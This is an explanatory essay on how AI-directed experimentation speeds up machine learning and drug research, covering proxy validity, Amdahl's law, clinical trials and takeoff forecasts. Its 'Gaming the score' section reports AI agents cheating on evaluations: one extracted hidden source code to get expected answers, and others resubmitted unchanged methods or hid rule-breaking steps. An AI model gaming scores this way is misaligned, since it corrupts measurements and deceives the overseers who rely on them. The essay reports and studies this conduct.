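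OpenAI's latest data also show that agents' abilities are uneven. *Research acceleration* reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one, even though both are mostly execution. According to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although one specialist in the first stage of training said that an agent had suggested important ideas.

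### Small models as proxies for large ones

Training a leading AI model is too expensive to repeat for every idea, so researchers test ideas on small models and hope that the best ones also work at full size. Small training runs are often a good proxy for a large model's pretraining loss, which is its average error at predicting text. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a team that accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from runs that used a thousandth of the computing power.

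Choosing between two methods is harder, because the better one may depend on scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more computing power it needed. Most improvements cut the computing power needed by less than half. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the change from an older type of network, the LSTM, to today's Transformer, made training less than 10 times more efficient.

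They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extended the trend to the computing power of a typical notable model in 2023 and got a factor of 352 for an early Transformer. In total, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from two changes that become more valuable as models grow.

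One of these was the Transformer, and the other corrected a mistake that researchers had made partly because they relied on small models. An influential 2020 analysis by Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with more computing power to use most of it for larger models and relatively little for more training data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow equally. Gundlach estimates that following the older advice would have wasted nearly three-quarters of the computing power used to train a typical notable model in 2023. The waste would have been greater for the largest models. However, nobody knows how many developers followed the advice.

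Small runs could lead to the wrong choice of method. In a hypothetical example, change A halves the computing power a model needs, whatever its size. Change B makes a small model slightly worse, but its benefit doubles with every hundredfold increase in scale.

| Training compute, relative to the small run | Efficiency gain from A | Efficiency gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
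| 10,000 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 6.4 |

A laboratory that tested a thousand ideas only at the smallest scale would keep A and discard B, no matter how cleverly it chose them. To avoid discarding B, it would need larger runs or a theory of why B improves with scale.

Gundlach's own models had at most 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation, and a small error in the measured trend would change it a lot. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reason for the pattern. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building ever larger ones. If computing power had stopped growing, they might have found more improvements that work at small scale.

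Some methods have the opposite problem and look best in small runs. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes a study of optimisers, the rules that adjust a model's weights during training, in which one popular family's advantage shrank as models grew. The ranking also changed with the length of training. Anthropic had a similar problem in a safety project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Its agents recovered 97% of the performance that weak supervision normally loses, compared with 23% for two people working for about a week, but the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products.

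Researchers can sometimes improve the proxy by changing one setting. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports on more than 20,000 training runs that tested how well small models rank different mixtures of training data. With standard settings, the correlation between the small models' rankings and the large models' was below 0.75. Reducing the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, improved the correlation.

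### Gaming the score

A molecule can interfere with an assay by accident, but an AI agent can also search for ways to raise its score without doing the task. More capable agents may find more of these ways.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

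| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The problem was obvious because METR's staff looked at how the model had obtained its answers. A laboratory that let agents optimise the score overnight and read only the leaderboard could have missed it.

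Chen's team found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs and excluded those runs. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Others had built training data to imitate the benchmark or hidden a step that broke the rules. The checks were essential because a search that keeps only the best result will pick a cheating run if its false score is high enough. Even at a rate of 2.4%, the chance of at least one cheat in 150 independent attempts is 97%.

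Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, and their agents dropped attractive claims when later tests contradicted them. But research without a fixed score can go wrong in ways that are harder to notice. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents could produce convincing safety research with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents spot. A company that believed the research might then release a dangerous model.

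### Computing power as laboratory capacity

Agents can write proposals much faster than a company can test them. A company with more chips can test more of them, just as a drug company with more robots can screen more compounds. The computing time needed for each experiment varies widely. Chen's 150 methods for one failure needed about 75 GPU-hours of training in total. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), experiments on training a model to write code averaged about 400 GPU-hours each, so 150 of them would take about 60,000.

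*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) points out that much computing power goes to experiments that researchers later discard, so better selection saves computing power. Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 predict the results of experiments before anyone ran them. Across five research settings, the model's predicted ranking correlated with the real one at 0.51 on average when the model had only a description of each setting and experiment. The correlation rose to 0.77 when it also had records of earlier experiments in the same setting.

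The formula for the best of several candidates gives a rough estimate of how many tests the predictions save. Suppose an agent has 16 proposals but can test only one. If the predictions correlate with the results at 0.77, the proposal with the highest prediction is expected to score 1.37 standard deviations above average. The agent would have to test about seven proposals at random and keep the best to do as well. At a correlation of 0.51, it would have to test only about three.

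In a realistic search with 24 experiments on a small language model, Wang's team found a smaller benefit. Compared with starting without records, starting with records from the same setting raised the best improvement by 15.8%, and starting with records from other settings raised it by 11.6%. Past results helped far more than extra reasoning. In one setting, raising the model's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at low effort increased it to 0.89. Records of failed experiments are therefore worth keeping, and a company that has run many experiments has an advantage in choosing the next ones.

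However, these predictions are about small runs. If a prediction correlates with the small run at 0.77 and the small run correlates with the large one at 0.75, the prediction correlates with the large run at only about 0.58, assuming the errors are unrelated. Better selection reduces the number of small experiments a laboratory needs, but the laboratory still needs large experiments to check whether the small ones predict their results.

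OpenAI's staff seem to consider computing power very valuable even when they have agents. In a survey of 101 people in its research organisation, the median respondent would have given up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep advanced coding agents for three months. By this measure, all the agents are worth about as much as a third of the team's computing power. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that available computing power and researchers' use of agents had both grown at the same time. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase came from each. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that more research activity does not by itself show faster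 scientific progress.

### How far the lesson of poor proxies carries over

Poor proxies are easier to correct in machine learning than in drug research. An AI company, like a materials laboratory, can test what its proxy rejected. It can take a method that did badly in a small model and use it to train a larger one. It can run thousands of these tests at moderate scale, measure ρ directly and correct the small runs. The blind-selection explanation should therefore hold more often in machine learning than in drug research, especially for tasks such as speeding up code, where the score is close to the goal.

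AI-directed experimentation is less able to escape the failures of brute-force screening as models approach the largest size a company can afford. A full-scale run may occupy much of the company's computing power for months, so it can run few final tests, and the methods that reach them have all done well in smaller ones. A drug company choosing what to take into Phase III is in much the same position. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that how much computing power limits AI research depends heavily on whether progress requires experiments at this scale.

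Even a full-scale run can be judged by the wrong measure. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies use pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress, and published its own figures. The blogger thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because most of the improvement came from later stages of training. A loop that optimised only pretraining loss during those years would have missed most of what made the newer model useful.

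Developers can add benchmarks for reasoning, coding and honesty, and they learn within weeks of a release whether customers prefer the new model. They may wait much longer to learn whether it is safe in situations that nobody tested, and they have no large record of past successes and failures to check a proxy for this kind of safety against.

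## How the separate gains combine

AI can now help choose an experiment, interpret the result and sometimes predict it without running the experiment. The overall speedup in research depends on how long each step takes, how often a team repeats it, and how much of the work is outside this experimental cycle.

### Thirty turns of the loop

The time a laboratory needs to reach a result is

time = number of cycles × (choosing time + running time + interpreting time)

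Suppose a team needs 30 cycles to find a good compound. Each cycle takes 2 days to choose the experiment, 10 days to run it and 3 days to interpret the result, so the search takes 450 days. If AI chose and interpreted instantly, the search would still take 300 days, because the cells would still need 10 days per run. Better selection and predictive models reduce the number of cycles, but they don't shorten each run.

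| Change | Cycles | Days per cycle | Total days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 15 | 450 | 1 |
| Instant choosing and interpreting | 30 | 10 | 300 | 1.5 |
| Six times fewer cycles | 5 | 15 | 75 | 6 |
| Both | 5 | 10 | 50 | 9 |
| Both, with experiments that run twice as fast | 5 | 5 | 25 | 18 |

Faster robots help more when the thinking is also faster. Running experiments twice as fast would make the original search only 1.5 times as fast, but it would double the speed of a search in which thinking took no time.

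The sixfold cut matches the median acceleration factor in published benchmarks, but those benchmarks count experiments, not cycles. A laboratory that tests 96 compounds per cycle could cut its experiments sixfold by testing 16 per cycle and still need all 30 cycles. The ninefold gain is therefore optimistic for a laboratory that already works in large batches.

The quality of interpretation also affects the number of cycles. If AI interpreted every result instantly but its mistakes wasted one cycle in three, the team would need 45 cycles of 10 days each, which is 450 days again.

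According to OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026), self-driving laboratories shorten the loop from months to days. That is possible when the experiment itself is quick. In OpenAI's project with Ginkgo, each reaction took about 20 hours, so six rounds of reactions could in principle have finished within a week, but the project took six months. Most of that time presumably went to preparing thousands of mixtures, buying ingredients and fixing problems between rounds. Better robots and planning could shorten all of these steps.

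### Twelve years to a medicine

A drug takes 12 to 15 years on average to develop, according to Wellcome's *Unlocking the potential of AI in drug discovery* (2023). Suppose that five years of a twelve-year programme consist of cycles like those above, and that trials and approval take the other seven. A ninefold speed-up of the cycles would cut the five years to about seven months and the whole programme to about 7.6 years, making the programme only 1.6 times as fast. Even if discovery took no time, trials and approval would still take seven years, so faster discovery could speed up the programme by a factor of at most 12/7, or about 1.7.

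Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who used the argument in the 1960s to show how little a computer gains from extra processors if part of its program has to run in sequence. If a share p of the original time becomes s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is 5/12 and s is 9. Making the loop another ten times as fast would save only six more months, which a company could also save by shortening the last seven years by 7%.

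The ceiling depends on how much of the programme is clinical development, for which OpenAI gives a median of 8.3 years for innovative drugs. That puts the ceiling at 1.4 times if the whole programme takes 12 years and 1.8 times if it takes 15. Average clinical development time also rose from 83.1 months in 2008–2013 to 89.8 months in 2014–2018. The FDA has cut its own review from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992, so review time isn't the main cause of the increase.

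Hudson (2026), in *Drug Discovery AI Has A Ground Truth Problem*, writes that every process runs at the speed of its slowest, least reliable step, and that protein folding was never that step in drug development. This is too strong as a claim about time, because the steps of a drug programme follow one another and their durations add up. Patients would benefit from getting a good drug four years earlier even if trials remained the longest step. But an unreliable step also reduces the number of drugs that succeed, which faster discovery does not fix.

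### Speed and yield

As Shaywitz recounts, Bender, Scannell and their colleagues ask in a 2026 Perspective why AI is visible everywhere in the drug industry except in its productivity statistics. Part of their answer is that AI has mostly improved the early steps of drug development, while in their comparison, success in clinical trials matters more than speed or cost.

Bender and Cortés-Ciriano had reached a similar conclusion in a 2021 paper also titled *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*. They calculated that changes in clinical success rates would have a larger effect than changes in speed or cost, so the most important decisions are which compound to take forward and how to run its trials. They complained that AI research concentrated much more on how to make a given compound than on which compound to make.

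A simplified calculation shows why success rates matter so much. It uses the pass rates from Mellnik and Scannell's typical pipeline and illustrative costs per candidate of $5 million before human trials, $15 million in Phase I, $40 million in Phase II, and $200 million in Phase III and approval. Each approved drug then costs about $720 million, including the failures. The table shows how much that figure falls when one stage improves by a fifth.

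| Stage improved | Saving if the stage costs 20% less | Saving if 20% fewer candidates fail |
|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | 2% | 1% |
| Phase I | 4% | 4% |
| Phase II | 5% | 15% |
| Phase III and approval | 9% | 11% |

Two-thirds of candidates fail Phase II in this pipeline. Cutting those failures by a fifth raises the pass rate from 34% to 47%, which produces 39% more approved drugs from the same starting candidates. This gain depends on the additional candidates that pass being good drugs. If the company just made Phase II easier to pass, the weak candidates would fail in Phase III at five times the cost.

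By contrast, if everything before human trials were free, the cost of an approved drug would fall by only 9%. Santoro (2026) argues similarly that AI companies have transformed the search for molecules, which was never the costly, failure-prone part of making a medicine.

K.Z. Szalay, who works at the AI drug company Turbine, draws on the 2021 model in an OECD essay called *AI in Drug Discovery*. He writes that cutting the failure rate by 20% at every step would halve the cost of a project, and that in the earliest phases it is better to cut costs than failures. The table supports his claim about the earliest phases, but his estimate of the saving looks too high, at least with these costs. Cutting every failure rate by a fifth doubles the number of approved drugs per starting candidate but lowers the cost of each approved drug by only 28%, because more candidates survive to the expensive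 trials.

These models measure how much an improvement is worth but not how hard it is to achieve. Making early research 20% cheaper may be a routine job for software, whereas nobody knows a reliable way to prevent a fifth of Phase II failures. In a July 2021 lecture, again titled *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, Bender explained part of why later failures are harder to prevent. Early on, software has to find a few hundred promising compounds among a million, and it doesn't matter much which good ones it misses. Later it has to predict that one particular compound won't cause any of a long list of harmful effects, with far less data to learn from.

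Speed does save some money, because companies have to finance their research until the drug sells. At 10% a year, a dollar spent 12 years before approval costs $3.14 by approval, and a dollar spent 7.6 years before costs $2.06. But faster discovery shortens the wait only for money spent on discovery, not for money spent on trials, which is most of the total.

A laboratory could also keep its five-year schedule and use the ninefold gain to search further. The company would then get a somewhat better candidate, but no sooner.

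Gains in predictive validity interfere with one another less than gains in speed do. In one of Mellnik and Scannell's examples, when the ρ of the tests before human trials rose from 0.2 to 0.4, the chance that an approved drug would be profitable rose by 7.6% if a later trial had a ρ of only 0.1, and by 8.6% if that trial had a ρ of 0.9. A company can therefore start improving its early tests without waiting for better trials.

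### Can the seven years shrink?

Amdahl's law treats the slow part as fixed, but drug trials aren't completely fixed. A company could run more candidates side by side, organise its trials differently or use biomarkers to get answers sooner.

Testing drugs in parallel saves time even without better proxies. In the pipeline above, a drug entering Phase I has an 11% chance of approval. Ten such drugs tested at once have a 70% chance of producing at least one approval within seven years, while testing them one at a time could take decades. But ten drugs also cost ten times as much to test, so the company gets no more approved drugs per dollar. The 70% also assumes that the drugs fail for unrelated reasons. If all ten act on one target, and that target has a one in five chance of being right, the chance of any approval cannot exceed 20%. Parallel trials therefore work best on a variety of targets,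 which AI doesn't supply if it mostly designs new molecules for familiar ones.

Companies can also remove delays from trials without any new biology. The Phase III trial of rentosertib will follow each patient for 52 weeks, yet Insilico expects it to run for more than three years. Shaywitz expects AI to help find patients, choose sites, draft regulatory documents and manage data. *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma* (Perrigo, 2026) describes one company, Formation Bio, that is using AI to speed up trials. OpenAI cites an estimate that such tools could cut the clinical phase by more than 20%. Combined with ninefold faster discovery, a 20% cut to the seven-year clinical phase would shorten the programme to 6.2 years and raise the overall speed-up from 1.6 to 1.9 times.

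Changing a trial's design can require a better proxy. In an adaptive trial, researchers follow rules set in advance to drop a dose or stop early as results come in. In psoriasis, the skin clears within weeks, so they can base these decisions on the outcome patients care about. But if the outcome takes a year to appear and the trial enrols everyone within six months, the last patient joins before anyone has a result, and the researchers would need a proxy that appears earlier and predicts the outcome.

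The financial gain from adaptive trials may also be modest. *Can adaptive clinical trials help to solve the productivity crisis* puts the cost per successful drug at $2.39 billion if 70% of drugs pass Phase III and $2.19 billion, or 8% less, if 80% pass. These pass rates are assumptions, not measured effects of adaptive designs.

Biomarkers could save the most time in slow diseases, but they always need validation first, which means waiting for the outcomes they are supposed to predict. A biomarker can still be useful when it saves no time. Mellnik and Scannell give the example of a Phase II trial that uses a biomarker causally tied to the disease and unaffected by placebo. A pass is better evidence that the drug works than a pass on a conventional measure that often improves in patients given a placebo, so the company wastes less money on Phase III.

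Dario Amodei has suggested a more radical change, in which trials become much faster as AI gets better at designing drugs. He guessed that they might take one year. He was replying to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, who had said that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, calls this common view flawed, arguing that a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier to progress.

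If trials and approval together took one year and discovery still took five, the twelve-year programme would be twice as fast. Ninefold faster discovery alone would make it 1.6 times as fast. With both changes, the programme would take just under 19 months, a speed-up of 7.7 times, because neither stage would limit the gain from speeding up the other.

Amodei's argument has a sound statistical basis. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of its size, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many patients, and a company can enrol them sooner. But a strong drug doesn't shorten the follow-up when the disease takes years to progress, or reduce the number of people needed to check for rare harm. A company has to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand. Drugs with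 very large effects also usually need the right target as well as a good molecule, so even this route to shorter trials depends partly on better proxies.

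## What takeoff forecasts assume about experiments

Amodei's guess about one-year trials is part of a much larger forecast that AI will make biology advance about ten times faster. This is one of several forecasts of a takeoff, a period in which AI capability, or technology in general, advances much faster than before because AI does the research. A takeoff could happen in three ways. AI could improve its own algorithms on chips that companies already own (the software feedback loop). It could speed up science and engineering in the physical world, including medicine. Or it could direct robots that build factories and more robots, making industry grow very quickly.

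All three routes need experiments, but some experiments are much faster than others. An AI company can test an idea on a small model within an hour, while a drug company waits years for results in patients. People running a robot factory have to use the robots to learn how long they last. Every takeoff forecast therefore makes assumptions, often unstated, about how much better AI will be at choosing experiments and how well the quick experiments predict the slow ones.

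### Amodei's virtual biologist

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines an AI system that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners, can use a computer as a person does, and works alongside millions of copies of itself. He describes it as a "virtual biologist" that does everything biologists do, including designing experiments, telling robots or people to run them, and inventing new ways to measure things. He thinks people underestimate such a system when they picture it as a better tool for analysing data.

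Amodei thinks some limits on progress remain even with greater intelligence. Much as economists study factors of production such as labour and land, he asks how much progress extra intelligence brings when the other factors stay the same. He lists five limits: the speed of the outside world (cells and animals take time to grow), a shortage of data, systems too complex to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects these to restrict progress heavily at first, and AI to find ways around many of them later.

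Amodei estimates that AI could speed up biological discovery at least tenfold and fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. Shimabukuro (2026) notes that this estimate already allows for the time that animal experiments and clinical trials take. Amodei gets the tenfold figure from the history of biology's most powerful tools, such as genome sequencing and CRISPR. A few such discoveries account for much of the field's progress, and scientists could have made many of them sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s, for example, but took about 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

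This applies the blind-selection explanation to a whole field, since it implies that good experiments were possible but nobody thought to run them. It seems right about CRISPR. But drug research has already had many powerful new tools. Scannell told Lubroth that anyone who expects AI to raise the industry's productivity should explain why it would do so when DNA sequencing, X-ray crystallography, genetically modified animals and recombinant proteins did not. Amodei wants more tools like these, which arrived while the number of drugs per dollar was falling. He could reply that some such tools have led to important treatments, including a CRISPR therapy for sickle cell disease, and that a very capable AI would make better use of the rest.

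### Why he expects faster trials

Amodei argues that many clinical trials are slow because the drugs barely work. A cancer drug that extends life by a few months needs a large trial to show that the benefit isn't due to chance, and regulators then have to weigh the small benefit against the side effects. A drug with a large effect needs fewer patients and gets a quicker decision. His example is the COVID-19 mRNA vaccines, which reached the public within a year. He thinks that if testing a drug took about a year and companies tested many at once, they could make a few attempts at each disease in five to ten years.

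Amodei also suggests that AI could develop cell and animal models, or simulations, that better predict what happens in people. His forecast is more careful than it looks from the headline figure, because it doesn't rely on better selection alone.

Counting the rounds of human testing that fit in a decade shows how much the forecast relies on better proxies. Suppose AI designs its first set of drugs instantly. If human testing takes seven years, those drugs finish in year 7 and a second set designed using their full results finishes in year 14, so the decade has room for only one complete round. If testing takes one year, it has room for ten. One round could be enough if the proxies are already good. If they are poor, most of the first drugs will fail, and AI won't get all the data it most needs until late in the decade, although early trials would provide some of it sooner.

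The COVID-19 vaccines could also be tested faster than many drugs. Infection was so common that within months enough people in the placebo groups had fallen ill to show whether the vaccines worked.

Teslo similarly objects that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Better molecules improve the chance of success, but someone still has to recruit a thousand patients, supply the hospitals and follow everyone for long enough. Teslo also sees a circular problem, because AI needs rich data from people, especially from small early trials, before it can design the better drugs that are supposed to speed up trials. Even good proxies may not be enough. Osteoporosis has strong preclinical models, but the cost of large trials for a chronic disease still deters companies.

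In a later essay, Amodei asked for changes in regulation. According to Transformer, he wants regulators to be ready for many treatments that "work really well out of the blue", and to avoid excessive scepticism about them. That could remove delays caused by caution or paperwork, but it would not shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years to see whether they are still in remission.

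Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, reports that he has since repeated to buyers of Anthropic's shares the forecast that AI could cure cancer within a decade, and that the German politician Karl Lauterbach and several doctors called this impossible. MIT Technology Review rejected a broader version that included Alzheimer's disease, heart attacks and mental illness. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), it did so because a drug typically spends seven years in human testing. If that time can't shrink, every drug needed for these cures would have to enter trials within the next three years. "Impossible" is probably a fair description of curing all those diseases within a decade, but too strong for curing any one of them.

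### Scannell, Pierson, Narayanan and Kapoor

Scannell considers AI very useful but calls the wilder forecasts for drug research "preposterous". He borrows a distinction from Fred Steward, who studies innovation. Engineers with enough money can solve a technoscientific problem, such as landing on the Moon. A sociotechnical problem requires changes in economics, regulation and working methods at the same time, as the spread of refrigeration through the food supply did. Scannell considers AI in drug research mostly a sociotechnical problem.

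Scannell illustrates this with an analogy from Shaywitz. When American factories first got electricity, many owners replaced the steam engine with one huge electric motor and kept the old belts and shafts. Productivity rose only slightly until they rebuilt the factories, over 20 or 30 years, to bring power to each workstation. Scannell suspects that many new biotech companies are still at the huge-motor stage.

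Scannell also expects markets to absorb some of the gain. High prices for cancer drugs have drawn so many companies to a limited set of targets that he thinks failure rates have probably risen, and cheap AI-designed molecules could cause more crowding like this. Amodei might answer that a sufficiently capable AI would help redesign the factory as well as replace the motor. That could shorten the 20 or 30 years, but hospitals, insurers and regulators would still have to agree to the new design. Scannell doesn't estimate how long that would take, so his argument gives more reason to doubt Amodei's dates than to doubt that the change will come.

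Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley, has more reason than most to hope that Amodei is right, because he was once her mentor and she carries a mutation that gives her a very high risk of cancer. In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (The Atlantic, June 2026), she writes that AI does best where it can generate unlimited data, experiment freely and see exactly what happened. Chess is the clearest case, and mathematics and coding share many of these properties. Cancer data are finite, researchers can't experiment freely on patients, and the data show only imperfectly how the disease works. Pierson is certain that AI will contribute to a cure, but she doesn't expect one soon enough to bet her life on it.

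In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the doubt to science as a whole. They argue that the number of published papers has grown enormously without a matching rise in progress, so producing papers can't be the bottleneck. Using AI to produce more of them is like adding lanes to a road when the delay is at the toll booth. This pattern resembles Eroom's law, but scientific progress is harder to measure than drug approvals, so the evidence is weaker. Their argument also applies better to AI that helps people write papers than to AI that could check whether they are right.

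### Researchers, chips and the software loop

The software feedback loop needs no patients, but it does need computing power for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu describe it with this equation:

rate of improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the computing power available for experiments, and L is research labour, both human and AI. Each advance makes the next proportional improvement easier to find if φ is above 1, and harder if φ is below 1. λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and θ is a constant. There is a feedback loop because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, which increases L.

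The function F combines labour and computing power into research effort:

F(K, L) = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on computing power, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily labour can replace it. If σ is above 1, a company with plenty of researchers can make up for scarce chips, for example by choosing its experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, extra researchers soon run out of experiments to run, and research effort reaches a ceiling. (At exactly 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).)

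The condition for explosive growth depends on σ:

- if σ < 1, φ must be above 1
- if σ = 1, φ + (1 − γ)λ must be above 1
- if σ > 1, φ + λ must be above 1

Whitfill and Wu consider a φ above 1 implausible, because growth would then explode even with a fixed number of human researchers. The table below shows how much σ matters in an invented example with a φ of 0.4, a λ of 0.8 and equal weights on labour and computing power. The last column assumes that AI already does nearly all the research and that the first doubling of A takes six months.

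| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour and the same chips | Each doubling of A, compared with the previous one | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | takes 52% longer | 61 years |
| 1 | 10 times | takes 15% longer | 10 years |
| 2.58 | 35 times | takes 13% less time | 2.9 years |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of chips and staff between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gave a σ of 2.58, the value in the table's last row. But leading models also grew, so an experiment close to full size became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted those large experiments instead of raw computing power, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically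 indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without also running more large experiments.

The same 27 yearly observations therefore suggest either that an explosion is possible or that it is very unlikely, depending on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. In the version with large experiments, x represents the value of small runs. If researchers can extrapolate accurately from runs a thousandth of full size, x is 1,000. A constant x, however large, does not affect whether an explosion occurs. If AI kept getting better at extrapolating, x would grow and the shortage of large experiments would ease. With the φ and λ from the table and a σ below 1, growth would become explosive if each doubling of A raised x by more than about 68%, but nobody has measured whether x grows.

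The data are also rough. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company spent a third as much computing power on research as on training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate for the same company and year attributed 90% of its research and development computing to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in the ratio would not affect σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but the estimate for large experiments could be badly wrong if the ratio changed a lot over the decade.

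*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a different bottleneck, the research tasks that only people can do. Better technology lets each chip do more AI research and reduces the share of these tasks, but the ones that remain hold back the rest because the tasks depend on one another. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments by design, so it can't show whether small runs are good enough.

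### Research taste

AI researchers use "research taste" to mean skill at knowing which experiments are worth running and what to conclude from them. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, includes it as a separate factor in its model. Programming labour and computing power determine how many experiments a company can run, and taste determines how much it learns from each:

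research effort = number of experiments × research taste

Because taste multiplies the other inputs to research, a company with a fixed number of chips could double its research effort by doubling its taste. If taste improves quickly enough as AI improves, the software loop could speed up even when labour is a poor substitute for computing power. The forecast then depends heavily on how far taste can rise.

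Part of research taste is predicting which idea will do best in a small run, but the gain from this skill is limited. If small-run results correlate with full-size results at 0.75, an AI that predicted every small run perfectly would get three-quarters of the gain it would get from knowing the full-size results. A researcher with good taste also suspects when a small run is misleading and knows which larger run would check it, which in effect makes small runs a better guide to full-size results. A single number for taste combines these two skills, although AI may acquire them at very different rates.

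Early successes may also be a poor guide to how far taste can take the loop. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot can clear the low branches quickly and still be little use higher up. On this view, a company whose agents find a hundred small improvements in one month shouldn't expect another hundred the next.

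### Is the loop strong enough yet?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, asks whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the number of people and chips stayed fixed. It would if

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

Each term measures how strongly one quantity responds to another. For the return to research, Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, which gives 1. They put the effect of algorithms on capability at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The middle term is largely unknown, but given the other two, it must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so a model that scores one point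 higher on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

They compare this threshold with what Anthropic's staff report. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Staff later estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of 9% per point, so the loop is not yet strong enough. Reaching the threshold would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain. The fourfold estimate is also probably too high, since METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2 to 4% per point.

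The result could easily change, though. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With everything else unchanged, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort grew tenfold a year while efficiency tripled, the threshold would be about 32%. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

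Progress might also speed up for a while and then stall. Making half of the training process 100 times cheaper would cut the total cost only about in half, by the same logic as Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, and less with new architectures. If so, the tasks that agents do best would produce a burst of progress, after which slow experiments would limit further progress.

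A company can also buy more chips. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown about elevenfold every two years. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips. But chips need factories, power stations and buildings, and local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

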